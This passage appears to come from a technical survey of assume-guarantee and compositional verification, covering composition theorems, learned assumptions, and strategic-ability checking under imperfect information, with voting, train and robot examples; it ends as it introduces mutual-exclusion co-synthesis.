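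Without the extra step, the guarantee would only have to last as long as the assumption, and a run in which c and d both become 1 in the same step would satisfy both contracts. If only one component can act in each step, no single step can break both the assumption and the guarantee, so the extra step is not needed. This is why the safety argument for the lift depended on its two units taking turns.

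### The composition theorem

Abadi and Lamport's composition theorem extends the argument to any number of components. Suppose component j has the contract Eⱼ ⊳ Mⱼ, for j from 1 to n, and the designers want the whole system to satisfy E ⊳ M, where E is an assumption about the outside world. As before, let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P. It keeps the part of P that a finite run can violate and drops the rest. The theorem has these conditions:

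- Ē ∧ M̄₁ ∧ … ∧ M̄ₙ ⇒ Eᵢ, for every component i;
- Ē₊ ∧ M̄₁ ∧ … ∧ M̄ₙ ⇒ M̄;
- E ∧ M₁ ∧ … ∧ Mₙ ⇒ M.

If they all hold, every run that satisfies all the component contracts also satisfies E ⊳ M.

The condition on Eᵢ requires that the guarantees, together with the outside assumption, imply what each component relies on. The other two require that the guarantees together achieve the goal. The formula Ē₊ is true of runs that obey Ē for ever and of runs that obey it up to some point, after which the system's variables stop changing. Using it in place of Ē ensures that the goal still holds at the step in which the outside world breaks E. Each condition is an ordinary claim about a system in which all the guarantees hold and contains no conditional promises. Engineers already know how to check such claims.

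The proof follows the copying example. Suppose E holds and the first n states respect every guarantee. If the run stopped there and repeated its last state for ever, the safety parts of the guarantees would still hold, because Abadi and Lamport's specifications never forbid a repeated state. The covering condition then implies that the first n states respect every assumption. Each contract therefore ensures that its guarantee holds for one more state, and the argument repeats.

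For the promises that c and d stay 0, E is "true" and the conditions hold immediately. For the promises that c and d eventually become 1, the theorem rightly does not apply. Any finite run can be continued so that c becomes 1, so M̄₁ contains every trace, and likewise M̄₂. The covering condition would then require d to become 1 in every possible trace, which is false.

In practice, therefore, assumptions have to be safety properties. Where a component needs a liveness assumption, Abadi and Lamport move it into the guarantee. The lift's designers would promise that if the doorway is clear infinitely often (□◇free), the lift answers every call.

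Timing also matters when the parts are larger. Abadi and Lamport connect two queues, each with room for N items, and prove that together they behave like one queue with room for 2N + 1, where the extra place is the channel between them. In the version of the model where system and environment never act at once, this claim is false without an added assumption that no two components change their outputs simultaneously. Otherwise, the first queue might accept an item in the same step in which the second hands one out, and the specification of the large queue excludes such a step.

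A companion result, the decomposition theorem, lets designers refine the parts of a whole system separately. For example, suppose a program finds the greatest common divisor of a and b. One process subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. In a more realistic version, the first process copies b into a private variable, then compares and subtracts. On its own this is wrong, since b may change after the copy, but it is correct if b never changes while a is larger. With the theorem, designers can check this assumption against the simple description of the other process, which changes b only when b is larger, without examining the two detailed programs together.

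### What circular rules leave out

The composition theorem is *sound*, meaning that it never proves anything false. A rule is *complete* if it applies in every case where the reasoning would be correct. Maier (2003) showed in *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* that, under certain conditions, such rules cannot be both.

Maier's setting has very little structure. Systems and properties are elements of one ordered set with a greatest element, in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound. For sets of traces, the order is inclusion and the greatest lower bound is intersection, so a system s satisfies a property p if s ⊆ p, and composing two systems means intersecting them. The typical circular rule is then

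if s₁ ∩ p₂ ⊆ p₁ and s₂ ∩ p₁ ⊆ p₂, and a side condition holds, then s₁ ∩ s₂ ⊆ p₁ ∩ p₂.

The rule is unsound without the side condition. The theorem is that no rule meeting all of the following hypotheses can be both sound and complete.

- It is an assume-guarantee rule: nothing on the left of its conclusion (the systems and any outside assumption) appears on the right of a premise.
- It is circular, in the sense that the premises alone do not entail the conclusion.
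- It is compositional: no premise mentions both systems, and the side condition combines finitely many tests, each of which involves at most one of the systems and has finitely many possible results.
- The ordered set contains an infinite *fork*, an infinite set with one member that is the greatest lower bound of every two distinct members. Sets of traces contain one as soon as there are two different states.

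Completeness here means that the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are.

The copying variables show why. Let P be the set of traces in which c and d stay 0. For each i, let Sᵢ allow the traces in P and one more, in which both values become 1 at step i and stay there. Let both components promise P. The premises hold for every pair of these systems, since Sᵢ ∩ P ⊆ P. If two different systems Sᵢ and Sⱼ run together, they have only the traces in P in common, so the conclusion is true. If Sᵢ runs with a copy of itself, the pair still allows the extra trace, so the conclusion is false. A sound and complete side condition must therefore accept a pair exactly when its two systems differ. Suppose its tests on the first component have K possible combinations of results. Among K + 1 systems, at least two, say Sᵢ and Sⱼ, produce the same results in that position. The side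 condition accepts Sᵢ with Sⱼ, so it also accepts Sⱼ with Sⱼ, for which the conclusion is false.

Maier's theorem leaves two options. A rule can examine both systems together, which gives up the advantage of working in parts, or the person doing the proof can supply auxiliary assertions that appear in neither the systems nor the goal. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) take the second option in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods*. They therefore use a different notion of completeness, which requires that for every true conclusion, some choice of auxiliary assertions makes the premises true.

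Their first example shows what goes wrong without such assertions. Two components juggle four tokens, one for each hand. At each step l₁ receives what was in r₂, r₁ what was in l₁, l₂ what was in r₁, and r₂ what was in l₂. All four hands start full, so they stay full, and in particular □(l₁ ∧ l₂) holds. But if each component promises only that its left hand stays full, the circular argument fails, because the next content of l₁ comes from r₂, which neither promise covers. Each component also has to promise that its right hand stays full.

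The other example shows a limit of Abadi and Lamport's decomposition theorem. One process keeps copying y into x. The other keeps setting y to true, and may set it to false only when x is already true. Together they make x and y true infinitely often. The copier can make x true infinitely often only if y keeps becoming true, which is a liveness property. The theorem allows only assumptions that follow from the safety parts of the guarantees. Here those parts contain every trace, so the theorem cannot prove the result. Abadi and Lamport had written that their decomposition rules are complete, but that this is of no significance because decomposition helps only when each part needs a simple assumption. Their completeness claim probably doesn't conflict with the example, because the theorem trivially covers every true claim if both processes may be treated as a single component, whereas Namjoshi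 and Trefler fix the division into two beforehand.

Their own rule handles both examples. For conditions p and q, let q ⊳ p mean that p holds at each position of the run provided q held at all earlier ones. To prove □(g₁ ∧ g₂), find assertions h₁ and h₂ such that

- component 1 satisfies (h₂ ∧ g₂) ⊳ (h₁ ∧ (h₂ ⇒ g₁)), and
- component 2 satisfies (h₁ ∧ g₁) ⊳ (h₂ ∧ (h₁ ⇒ g₂)).

At the first position there is nothing earlier to check, so h₁ and h₂ hold, and the implications then give g₁ and g₂. Every later position follows in the same way. For the jugglers, h₁ is r₁ and h₂ is r₂. For the copier, h₁ is "true" and h₂ is □◇y, which is allowed because the assertions may be temporal formulas. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that suitable assertions always exist, and that they need mention only the variables the two components share if the outside assumption concerns only those variables.

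They also found that circularity matters less than it seems, because a proof with their circular rule translates directly into a proof with a plain non-circular one:

if M₁ satisfies P whenever A holds, and M₂ satisfies A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

In the copying example, let A be the contract □(d = 0) ⊳ □(c = 0). The process that writes c satisfies A without any assumption. We can then check the process that writes d, assuming A, and prove that both values stay 0. The induction is still needed, but it now takes place inside this second check. The non-circular rule is also complete, because A can always be a full description of M₂, but that choice saves no work.

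### Moore machines

A recent algebraic treatment by Capucci and Myers puts the extra step in the model of the component instead of in the logic. A *Moore machine* has a set of states, an update function that computes the next state from the current state and input, and an output that depends only on the state. Its current output therefore cannot depend on its current input.

Each machine must first pass its own two checks, one on its next state and one on its output. To connect several machines, Capucci and Myers add a check on the wiring, which determines which outputs feed which inputs. Let αᵢ be the assumption on the inputs of machine i and γᵢ the guarantee on its outputs, and let α and γ be the assumption and guarantee of the whole. Substitute for each input the output or outside signal that the wiring connects to it. The wiring passes if

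γ₁ ∧ … ∧ γₙ ∧ α ⇒ α₁ ∧ … ∧ αₙ and γ₁ ∧ … ∧ γₙ ⇒ γ.

If every machine passes its own checks and the wiring passes this one, the assembled system satisfies its contract.

The process that writes c is a Moore machine whose state and output are c and whose next state is its input d. Its safe state is c = 0, its assumption is d = 0 and its guarantee is c = 0. The process that writes d is the same with c and d swapped. If both states are safe at one step, both guarantees hold at that step. Each guarantee is the other process's assumption, so both next states are safe, and the reasoning moves forward in time instead of in a circle.

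Without the delay, the circular argument would fail. Suppose we replace the two processes with two wires, one that keeps c equal to d at every instant and one that keeps d equal to c. Each wire keeps its value at 0 as long as the other does, but c = d = 1 from the start also satisfies both. The thesis *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* compared several kinds of component and contract and found that only Moore components with strictly causal contracts avoid circular dependence. In a strictly causal contract, a guarantee depends on the assumption only at earlier steps.

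Maier's theorem applies to the wiring check, as it does to an older circular rule for Moore machines. The engineer still has to choose the right safe states. The juggling components pass the check if a safe state requires both hands to be full, and fail if it requires only the left hand to be full. Capucci and Myers cover only safety, not promises that something eventually happens, so their check does not apply to the process that copies y. For safety, the same algebra also covers machines with random behaviour and systems governed by differential equations. They leave practical tools to future work.

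### Does proof by parts save work?

None of this shows that working in parts is worth the trouble. Leslie Lamport, who helped prove the composition theorem, argues in *Composition: A Way to Make Proofs Harder* (1998) that the method mostly rearranges a proof and adds to it. An ordinary proof about the whole system already considers the steps of one component at a time, because every step of the system is a step of some component. Splitting the specification changes the order of these cases but not their content, and someone also has to invent the assumptions and check the theorem's conditions.

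Lamport also estimates that a proof's length is roughly proportional to the length of the detailed specification times the length of the invariant (the statement that stays true at every step). The invariant grows in proportion to the specification, so the proof grows quadratically. He compares a published caching algorithm, specified in 50 lines, with the protocol that keeps a new computer's caches consistent, specified in 1,900 lines, and expects the second proof to be about 1,500 times as long. He thinks a clever abstraction will rarely shorten a proof by more than a factor of five.

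He allows two exceptions. Decomposition is unavoidable for a component that will be used in several systems, some of which do not exist yet. It is also worthwhile when the parts are small enough to verify with a *model checker*, a program that explores every state of a system automatically. He and Robert Kurshan had verified a multiplier circuit this way. Each multiplier was built from four multipliers of half the width, so one general argument covered every size.

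A person writing an invariant never lists the joint states of the system, so Lamport is right that avoiding them saves little. The exception for model checkers is large because a model checker may have to visit all of these states, and their number multiplies with each added component. Avoiding them could save an enormous amount of work if somebody can supply the assumptions with little effort. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani (1998), in *You assume, we guarantee*, tried the method on large verification problems and found that it offered no "instant solutions". Success depended critically on building suitable abstract models of the surrounding components. This supports Lamport's complaint about the extra work, and building these models is the part that would be most useful to automate.

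### Learning the assumption

Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu automated it in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification* (2003). They use the non-circular rule and search for A with L*, a learning algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* reconstructs an unknown set of finite sequences as a deterministic automaton, a machine with finitely many states and exactly one next state for each symbol. It can query whether a sequence belongs to the set and whether a candidate automaton is correct. If the candidate is wrong, L* receives a sequence that the candidate classifies incorrectly.

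The unknown set is the weakest assumption for M₁, which contains all the sequences of visible actions during which M₁ cannot violate P. A model checker answers each question about a single sequence by running M₁ on it. The loop then handles each candidate A as follows.

1. Check whether M₁ satisfies P under A. If it does not, A is too permissive, and the offending sequence goes back to L*.
2. Otherwise check whether M₂ satisfies A. If it does, the rule applies and the system satisfies P.
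3. If M₂ does not satisfy A, replay the offending sequence on M₁. If M₁ violates P along the way, the system has a real error, and the loop reports it. If not, A was too strict, and the sequence goes back to L*.

Let M₁ be the writer of c, M₂ the writer of d, and P the property □(c = 0). A search for an assumption might start with "anything may happen", which fails because d might become 1 for no reason and M₁ would copy it. The next candidate, "d never becomes 1", is enough for M₁ to satisfy P, but M₂ violates it because M₂ would copy a 1 from c. Replaying this sequence on M₁ shows that M₁ cannot put a 1 in c while d is 0, so the two processes together never produce the sequence and the candidate was too strict. The candidate "d becomes 1 only after c has" passes both checks. This is the contract □(c = 0) ⊳ □(d = 0), which took some care to formulate by hand.

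The loop must end because each candidate that L* proposes has more states than the last, and none has more than the automaton for the weakest assumption. If the search reaches the weakest assumption, step 1 succeeds and the later steps determine whether the system satisfies the property. The search often stops sooner because a stricter assumption is enough.

A deterministic automaton for the assumption A can be exponentially larger than the component whose behaviour it summarises, and using it then takes more computation than exploring the joint states it was meant to avoid. In *Automated Assume-Guarantee Reasoning by Abstraction Refinement*, Bobaru, Păsăreanu and Giannakopoulou propose building A instead as a simplified, possibly nondeterministic version of one of the components, and refining it where it proves too crude.

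### What the measurements found

Once a machine could produce the assumptions, researchers could test the method on many systems without the results depending on anyone's ingenuity. In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke tried every way of dividing each system into two parts, for a set of systems and properties. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and enlarged the systems by adding copies of their repeated tasks, to see whether checking a system in two parts could handle larger systems than checking it whole.

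Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify larger systems than checking the whole at once in only a few cases, and in those the largest system it could handle was only a few sizes larger. In principle, halving a system and checking each half separately might nearly double the number of tasks a tool can handle, so the assumptions must have used up most of the saving, or the halves must have stayed nearly as hard to check as the whole. The study tried every division into two parts, so a poor choice among those divisions can't explain the result. In an earlier report on the study, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke wrote that the result "raises doubts about the usefulness" of assume-guarantee reasoning, though they called it preliminary.

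Cobleigh also co-wrote the most direct reply, *Learning to divide and conquer* (Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2008), which appeared a few months before the longer version of the study. It describes five years' work on the learning framework and reports case studies in which the framework scaled significantly better than checking the whole system. The team had also changed the learning loop to start with only some of the actions that pass between the components and add others as needed, which keeps the assumption small. The two papers' findings are compatible, since the case studies show that the method can succeed on selected systems, while the study of all divisions shows how seldom it succeeds on an ordinary one. That study is the better guide for an engineer deciding whether to try the method on a new system, though both papers date from 2008 and the tools have changed.

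Comparing single checks also leaves out the reuse of assumptions. In *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh proposed using the method at more than one stage of development. Developers find the assumptions on abstract models of the design, where checking takes little computation, and later use them to check the code of each component. An assumption that takes more work to find than it saves on the first check may still save work overall across a dozen revisions of the code. This is close to Lamport's exception for reusable components, except that the reuse is across versions of one system rather than across different systems.

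More recent work returns to invariants, which Lamport regards as central to a correctness proof. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, automatically infer a separate invariant for each component. Their method ensures that the conjunction of these local invariants is an invariant of the whole system and is preserved by every step, so the whole system needs no separate proof. Two case studies give evidence that this can be more efficient than inferring one invariant for the entire system, and the local invariants also show what each component contributes to safety. Two case studies are not enough to overturn a survey of all divisions, and Lamport never disputed that compositional methods can save machine time. But the method automates the task he counted against compositional proof, which is working out what each component may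 assume about the others.

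## A vote under coercion: partners who do not see the same things

In the aircraft case, every member of a coalition could see the whole state, but few real partners can. Elections are a convenient example for studying what changes when they can't, because ballots are meant to hide how each person voted.

### A voter, a coercer and a proof

*Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) describes the smallest version of voting under coercion. A voter chooses between two candidates, and a coercer wants her to choose candidate 1. When she leaves the polling station, she can give the coercer proof of her vote, such as an official receipt or a phone picture of the ballot, or refuse. The coercer then punishes her or lets her go.

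The coercer can therefore face four situations: a proof of a vote for 1, a proof of a vote for 2, a refusal after a vote for 1, and a refusal after a vote for 2. He cannot tell the two refusals apart, but he can still punish any voter who does not show a proof of a vote for 1. Whatever the voter then does, she votes for candidate 1 or is punished, so she cannot enforce □(¬punished ∧ ¬voted₁), which a supporter of candidate 2 would want.

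The coercer cannot punish exactly the voters who disobeyed, because he would have to punish one kind of refusal and spare the other, and he cannot tell them apart. If the voting system gave out no proofs and nobody could photograph a ballot, all votes would look the same to him, and he would have to punish everyone or no one.

A formula about the voter's own abilities does not capture the protection that secrecy gives. ATL limits only the coalition's members to what they can observe, so ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩φ requires a strategy that works against every move of the coercer, including lucky guesses about a vote he cannot see. To express the value of secrecy, one has to state that the *coercer* is unable to do something, such as punish only the voters who disobey.

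Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, extended the scenario to any number of voters and one coercer. Each voter has three variables: her vote, what she has reported to the coercer (1, 2 or a refusal), and whether he has punished her. She votes, then shares the vote or refuses, then waits. The coercer sees every report but no votes. He can deal with the voters in any order, though only after each has reported or refused. A voter sees her own variables and the coercer's decision about her. The property is

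⟨⟨voter 1⟩⟩□(¬punished₁ ∨ voted₁ = 1),

which means that voter 1 can make sure she is never punished unless she has voted for candidate 1. This is easier than it looks. She can simply vote for candidate 1, and the formula then holds whatever the coercer does. The experiments with this property therefore measure how well the method copes with a growing election. They are no evidence that any voting system protects its voters.

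### Acting alike in situations that look alike

Write q ~ₐ q′ if agent a cannot tell state q from state q′. Under partial information, a strategy may use only what its agent observes. It comes in two variants:

- A *memoryless* strategy assigns a move to each state, and assigns the same move to q and q′ whenever q ~ₐ q′.
- A *full-memory* strategy (the literature says "perfect recall") assigns a move to each finite sequence of states, and assigns the same move to two sequences of equal length if the agent cannot tell them apart at any position.

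The aircraft, which had full information, needed no memory. With partial information, an agent may need memory to win. Suppose a guesser watches a ball go under one of two identical shells. A guesser who remembers where the ball went picks the right shell, but a memoryless guesser has to pick the same shell wherever the ball went, and so is wrong in one of the two cases. This difference is harmless for voting protocols. *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) uses memoryless strategies for them because the states already record everything the agents have observed, and modellers can add a fixed amount of memory to any model as extra variables.

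Memory does not help an agent who never saw what it needs to know. *Knowledge Sharing in Coalitions* (Jiang, Zhang and Perrussel, 2015) describes a shell game with two guessers. Guesser 1 sees where the ball goes but has no move to make, and guesser 2 has to pick a shell without having seen the ball. The pair would win if guesser 2 picked the shell with the ball, which it could do with full information. With partial information, guesser 2 has to pick the same shell wherever the ball is, so neither guesser can carry out the winning plan.

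If guesser 1 could cough once for left and twice for right, the pair would win again. Whether a coalition can reach its goal depends on which signals the model contains, and it is easy to leave them out or to assume too many. Jiang and colleagues instead change the definition so that the members of a coalition pool their knowledge before every move. Each member then has to act the same way only in situations that the whole group cannot tell apart. This suits partners with a free, instant and reliable channel, which the crews and the controller at Überlingen did not have.

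The definition must also specify which states a strategy has to win from. Suppose the ball is already under the left shell. "Always pick left" wins from this state, so guesser 2 has a winning strategy in the *objective* sense, though no reason to choose it. The *subjective* sense requires a strategy that wins from every state that some member of the coalition considers possible. Jamroga and colleagues prefer the subjective sense, and compare it to bridge or poker, where a plan should win for every hand the opponents might hold. Jiang and colleagues object that it can make a larger coalition weaker. For example, guesser 1, who has seen the ball, can guarantee alone that it is under the left shell, but the pair cannot, because guesser 2 thinks it may be under the right one.

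### Why the check becomes hard

The backward calculation from the aircraft case no longer works because it looks for a winning move in each state separately. In the shell game it finds "left" for one position of the ball and "right" for the other, and wrongly classifies the game as a win for the pair. Under partial information the moves in different states depend on each other, so an algorithm has to consider whole strategies.

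One could try every memoryless strategy in a finite model, but their number grows exponentially. Jamroga and colleagues give the exact complexity as Δ₂ᴾ-complete. Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can consult a solver for NP problems, whose proposed solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. With full information, the same check takes linear time.

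These figures are for models that list every state, whereas real tools read a compact description that may be exponentially smaller. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that for such descriptions the memoryless problem is complete for Pᴺᴱˣᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. This corrects an earlier result that placed the problem in a class thought to be smaller. With full information, checking ATL from a compact description is already complete for exponential time.

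With full memory there are infinitely many strategies. The problem is still decidable in exponential time for a single agent, because an algorithm can track the set of states the agent considers possible. For two partners, tracking this set is not enough, because each must also consider what the other may have seen, what the other thinks the first has seen, and so on.

Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* that no algorithm can solve this model-checking problem, even for two partners with partial information and full memory, a third agent who sees everything, and the safety goal □ok. Alur and colleagues had announced the result earlier, citing unpublished work by Yannakakis, but nobody had published a proof.

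The proof turns any Turing machine into such a game. The third agent's choices, which the partners can only partly observe, determine which cell of the machine's tape, or which gap between neighbouring cells, a run of the game follows. To keep ok true, the partners have to play the machine's next step. If that step is to move right, agent 1 has to play it in the run that follows the machine's current cell. Agent 1 cannot tell that run from the one that follows the gap to the right, so it plays the same step there. In the gap, agent 2 has to repeat the step. Agent 2 cannot tell the gap from the next cell, so it also plays the step in the run that follows the next cell, which is where the machine should now be. If the machine halts, no move keeps ok true. The partners can therefore enforce □ok exactly when the machine runs forever, and no algorithm can decide that for every machine.

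### Building the partners from a specification

Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, had already met the same obstacle in *synthesis*, the automatic construction of components from a specification. They start from a temporal formula and an *architecture*, which lists the processes and the connections between them. The task is to find finite-state programs, one for each process, that together satisfy the formula for all inputs from the environment. They proved that no algorithm can do this in general. Finkbeiner notes in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* that the problem is already undecidable with two independent processes.

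A proof in Finkbeiner and Schewe's *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* shows how a specification can exploit two processes' ignorance of each other. The environment sends each process its own start signal, which the other does not see. After its signal, a process must print successive snapshots of a Turing machine's computation, beginning with the correct first two. Whenever the two processes print consecutive snapshots at the same time, the snapshots they print next must also be consecutive.

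Suppose a process prints the first i snapshots correctly and then a wrong one. If the other process started exactly one snapshot later, the two are printing consecutive snapshots, and the next pair breaks the rule. The process cannot observe whether this has happened, so it has to print the true computation in every run. The specification also requires both processes to print the halting state, so a finite-state solution exists exactly when the machine halts.

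The theorem is about a method that would work for every specification, but many particular specifications for two independent processes are easy, such as requiring each process to copy its own input.

Finkbeiner and Schewe also found that synthesis is decidable exactly for the architectures without an *information fork*. An architecture has a fork if two processes whose programs must be synthesized receive information from the environment, directly or through other processes, and neither can infer everything the other receives. Checking for a fork takes O(n²v) time for n processes and v variables.

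| Architecture | Decidable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two processes with separate inputs | No | Neither can work out the other's input |
| The same, but one process also receives the other's input | Yes | One process has all the information |
| A pipeline or a one-way ring | Yes | Whatever reaches a process has passed through those before it |
| A two-way ring of five processes | No | Information can reach two of them by opposite routes |
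| The same ring with one of those two removed, or its program fixed in advance | Yes | Only one of the two is left to construct |

Without a fork, one can rank the processes by how much they know. A better-informed process can predict what a less-informed one will do, so the algorithm can handle them one at a time, starting with the best informed. Each additional lower-ranked process adds another exponential to the running time.

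The problem remains undecidable even if the two independent processes are connected so that each sees the other's output, because the specification can require each process to encrypt its output with a key that arrives with its private input. No engineer who wanted the processes to cooperate would write such a specification, but a general algorithm has to handle it.

*Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) shows that checking ATL* with full memory becomes decidable if the agents' observations form a hierarchy, meaning that of any two agents, one sees at least as much as the other. A fixed hierarchy is a narrow condition, however. *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015) notes that components often coordinate successfully without a fixed pipeline between them, and studies hierarchies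 that change or recur during a run.

Letting processes share more information when they synchronise also helps. In *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (2012), processes synchronise through shared variables and exchange what they know about the past each time. Under some restrictions, this makes synthesis decidable for tree-shaped systems such as a server with its clients, for which it is undecidable in Pnueli and Rosner's setting. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) extended this to all regular specifications that concern one process at a time. The algorithm takes exponential time for a server whose clients do not communicate with each other, and longer for deeper trees.

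One can use *bounded synthesis*, which looks for programs of a fixed size, for all the other architectures. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) explains that it works for any architecture and is good at finding small solutions. If no solution exists, one can keep raising the size forever without finding that out.

### Checking each agent against its neighbours

Assume-guarantee reasoning offers a way round the joint search. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, give each member i of the coalition C its own goal ψᵢ and an assumption Aᵢ about its surroundings. Two agents are neighbours if one reads the other's variables, and agents further away are linked through a chain of neighbours. For a chosen distance k, the rule has two conditions for every i in C:

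- agent i, running with Aᵢ in place of everything else, can enforce ψᵢ;
- the agents within distance k of i, running together, satisfy Aᵢ.

If they hold, the coalition can enforce all the goals ψᵢ together in the full system.

The assumption is a small automaton that can produce every sequence of values that the neighbours might show to agent i, and perhaps other sequences. A strategy that succeeds against all of these also succeeds against the real neighbours. Each member can carry out its strategy without knowing what its partners have seen, because the strategy depends only on that agent's local states.

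The rule also avoids the circularity of the copying processes, because the neighbours must satisfy Aᵢ without relying on any guarantee from agent i. Aᵢ may therefore contain liveness requirements, which Abadi and Lamport's theorem does not allow in assumptions.

The rule is sound for both memoryless and full-memory strategies. With full memory, it replaces an undecidable question about a coalition with several questions about single agents, each decidable in exponential time. A failed attempt is inconclusive, because the coalition may still be able to win.

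Mikulski and colleagues show this with two trains that share a tunnel. A light is either red, green for train 1, or green for train 2. A train can enter or leave the tunnel only when the light is green for it. The controller gives green only to a waiting train and returns to red once that train has passed through. The trains share the goal that both pass through infinitely often. They can achieve this if each train, after leaving the tunnel, returns to the entrance only while the light is green for the other, so that they take turns.

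The rule cannot prove this. The only way to split the goal is to have each train guarantee its own visits, and train 1 cannot do that alone, because the controller could serve train 2 every time or train 2 could stop in the tunnel for good. Neither would happen under the joint plan, but the rule allows for everything the neighbours *can* do, as if they were opponents.

A slightly different goal, that the light turns green for each train infinitely often, does split. Train 2 can guarantee this for train 1 by staying away until it happens, and train 1 can do the same for train 2. These guarantees are possible because both trains can see the light. Neither train can guarantee anything about the other's visits, since it cannot see the other's position.

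The remedy of Mikulski and colleagues is to split the coalition into groups instead of single agents. Each group must have a joint strategy for its members' goals, given an assumption about everyone outside the group. This rule is complete, but only in a weak sense. One can always put the whole coalition into a single group, and that amounts to the original problem. The two trains need exactly this, so grouping saves nothing on the coalition's side there. It helps when a large coalition consists of small teams that depend little on each other. (Assume-guarantee synthesis, in the next case, lets a partner's own goals count in the assumption.)

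### What the experiments measured

For the voting model, Mikulski and colleagues wrote the assumption by hand. It is a simplified coercer who waits only for voter 1's report, however he treats the other voters. They set a two-hour limit. The table gives the time for an approximate method that bounds the answer.

| Voters | States, whole model | Time | States, with assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
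| 2 | 529 | under 0.1 s | 161 | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 12,167 | 0.8 s | 1,127 | under 0.1 s |
| 4 | 279,000 | 30 s | 7,889 | 0.5 s |
| 5 | 6.4 million | over 2 h | 55,200 | 8 s |
| 6 | no model within 2 h | – | 386,000 | 135 s |
| 7 | no model within 2 h | – | no model within 2 h | – |

Each extra voter multiplies the size of the whole model by 23 and that of the reduced model by 7. The growth is still exponential, but the assumption raises the limit from four voters to six. A plain search through the possible strategies took less than 0.1 seconds wherever it finished, so the obstacle was the size of the model rather than the search. The short search times are consistent with how simple a winning strategy is, since voter 1 can satisfy the property by voting for candidate 1.

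*STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski, Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022) describes a tool that builds the assumption automatically by combining the nearby agents and dropping every variable that the agent being checked does not read. On the same property, checking the whole model ran out of memory at four voters, while checking with the assumption handled five in 11 seconds. The paper notes that the coalition here has only one member, so there was no goal to split. The voting experiments therefore test the assumption about the agent's surroundings but not goal splitting, which is the harder half of the method.

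The 2023 experiments test this on robots that carry packages from a production line to a storage area. In one set, the robots have to keep their energy above zero until at least one package arrives. Mikulski and colleagues guessed that the first robot had enough energy to deliver a package alone, so the others only had to preserve their own energy. With two robots, three locations and three units of energy, the whole model had 110,000 states, and the approximate method ran for 13 seconds without reaching a conclusion. Splitting the problem this way let the method confirm the goal in half a second, on 9,116 states. With three robots and the same settings, the whole model did not fit in memory, while the split version took 58 seconds. Neither approach worked with four robots.

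The split made the answer conclusive as well as faster because of how the approximate method works. The method first checks whether the coalition would win with full information. If not, the coalition cannot win with less. The method then tests a stricter condition that guarantees a winning strategy under partial information. If the coalition passes the first test but fails the second, the result is inconclusive. This happens often for coalitions but less often for single agents, which are all the split leaves to check.

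In the other set, a robot may have too little energy to reach the storage area from the production line, so the robots have to work in pairs. With two robots there is only one pair, so splitting the model into pairs did not make it smaller. With four robots the whole model did not fit in memory, while the version split into pairs had 48,000 states. With six robots the split version had 580,000 states, and the plain search took 0.36 seconds. The eight-robot case exceeded the time limit. The approximate method was inconclusive at every size because a pair is still a coalition.

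In both sets, a person had to work out how to divide the goal before the computer could begin. The STV+AGR tool generates assumptions, but its users still have to write the goal for each group. Mikulski and colleagues say the main challenge is finding the right assumptions and dividing the goal.

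## Mutual exclusion and contract signing: partners who compete, but not at their own expense

When the goal was divided between the two trains, train 1 had to allow for train 2 stopping in the tunnel forever, even though train 2 would then miss its own goal too. In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis* (2007), Chatterjee and Henzinger proposed excluding such self-defeating behaviour by designing each component for a partner that may obstruct it but will not violate its own specification to do so.

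The method was developed for *co-synthesis*, the automatic construction of several processes that each have their own specification. The main example is mutual exclusion. As noted at the start, a system can meet that requirement by doing nothing, so here each process must also get its turn.

### Two processes and one critical section

Two processes share something that only one may use at a time, such as a printer. The part of a program that uses it is the *critical section*. At every step a scheduler picks the process that moves next. The scheduler is an adversary whose only restriction is fairness, which means that each process must get infinitely many turns. It may still let one process take a thousand steps before the other takes its next one.

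The processes communicate through three shared variables. Process 1 sets flag[1] to true when it asks to enter, process 2 does the same with flag[2], and the variable turn has the value 1 or 2. Process 1 runs this loop:

1. Set flag[1] to true and turn to 2.
2. Wait as long as a certain condition, the *guard*, is true.
3. Enter the critical section, stay for some finite time and leave.
4. Set flag[1] to false.
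5. Do other work, possibly for ever, or go back to the start.

Process 2 runs the same loop with 1 and 2 exchanged. If inᵢ means that process i is in its critical section, the specification of process i is

Φᵢ = □¬(in₁ ∧ in₂) ∧ □(flag[i] → ◇inᵢ).

The safety half of the specification, mutual exclusion, is the same for both processes. The liveness half, starvation freedom, concerns only process i and requires that whenever it asks to enter its critical section, it eventually does.

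The guard is the main part left to design. Three variables with two values each allow 256 guards, but Chatterjee and Henzinger discard all but eight as useless. That leaves 64 pairs of guards to choose from.

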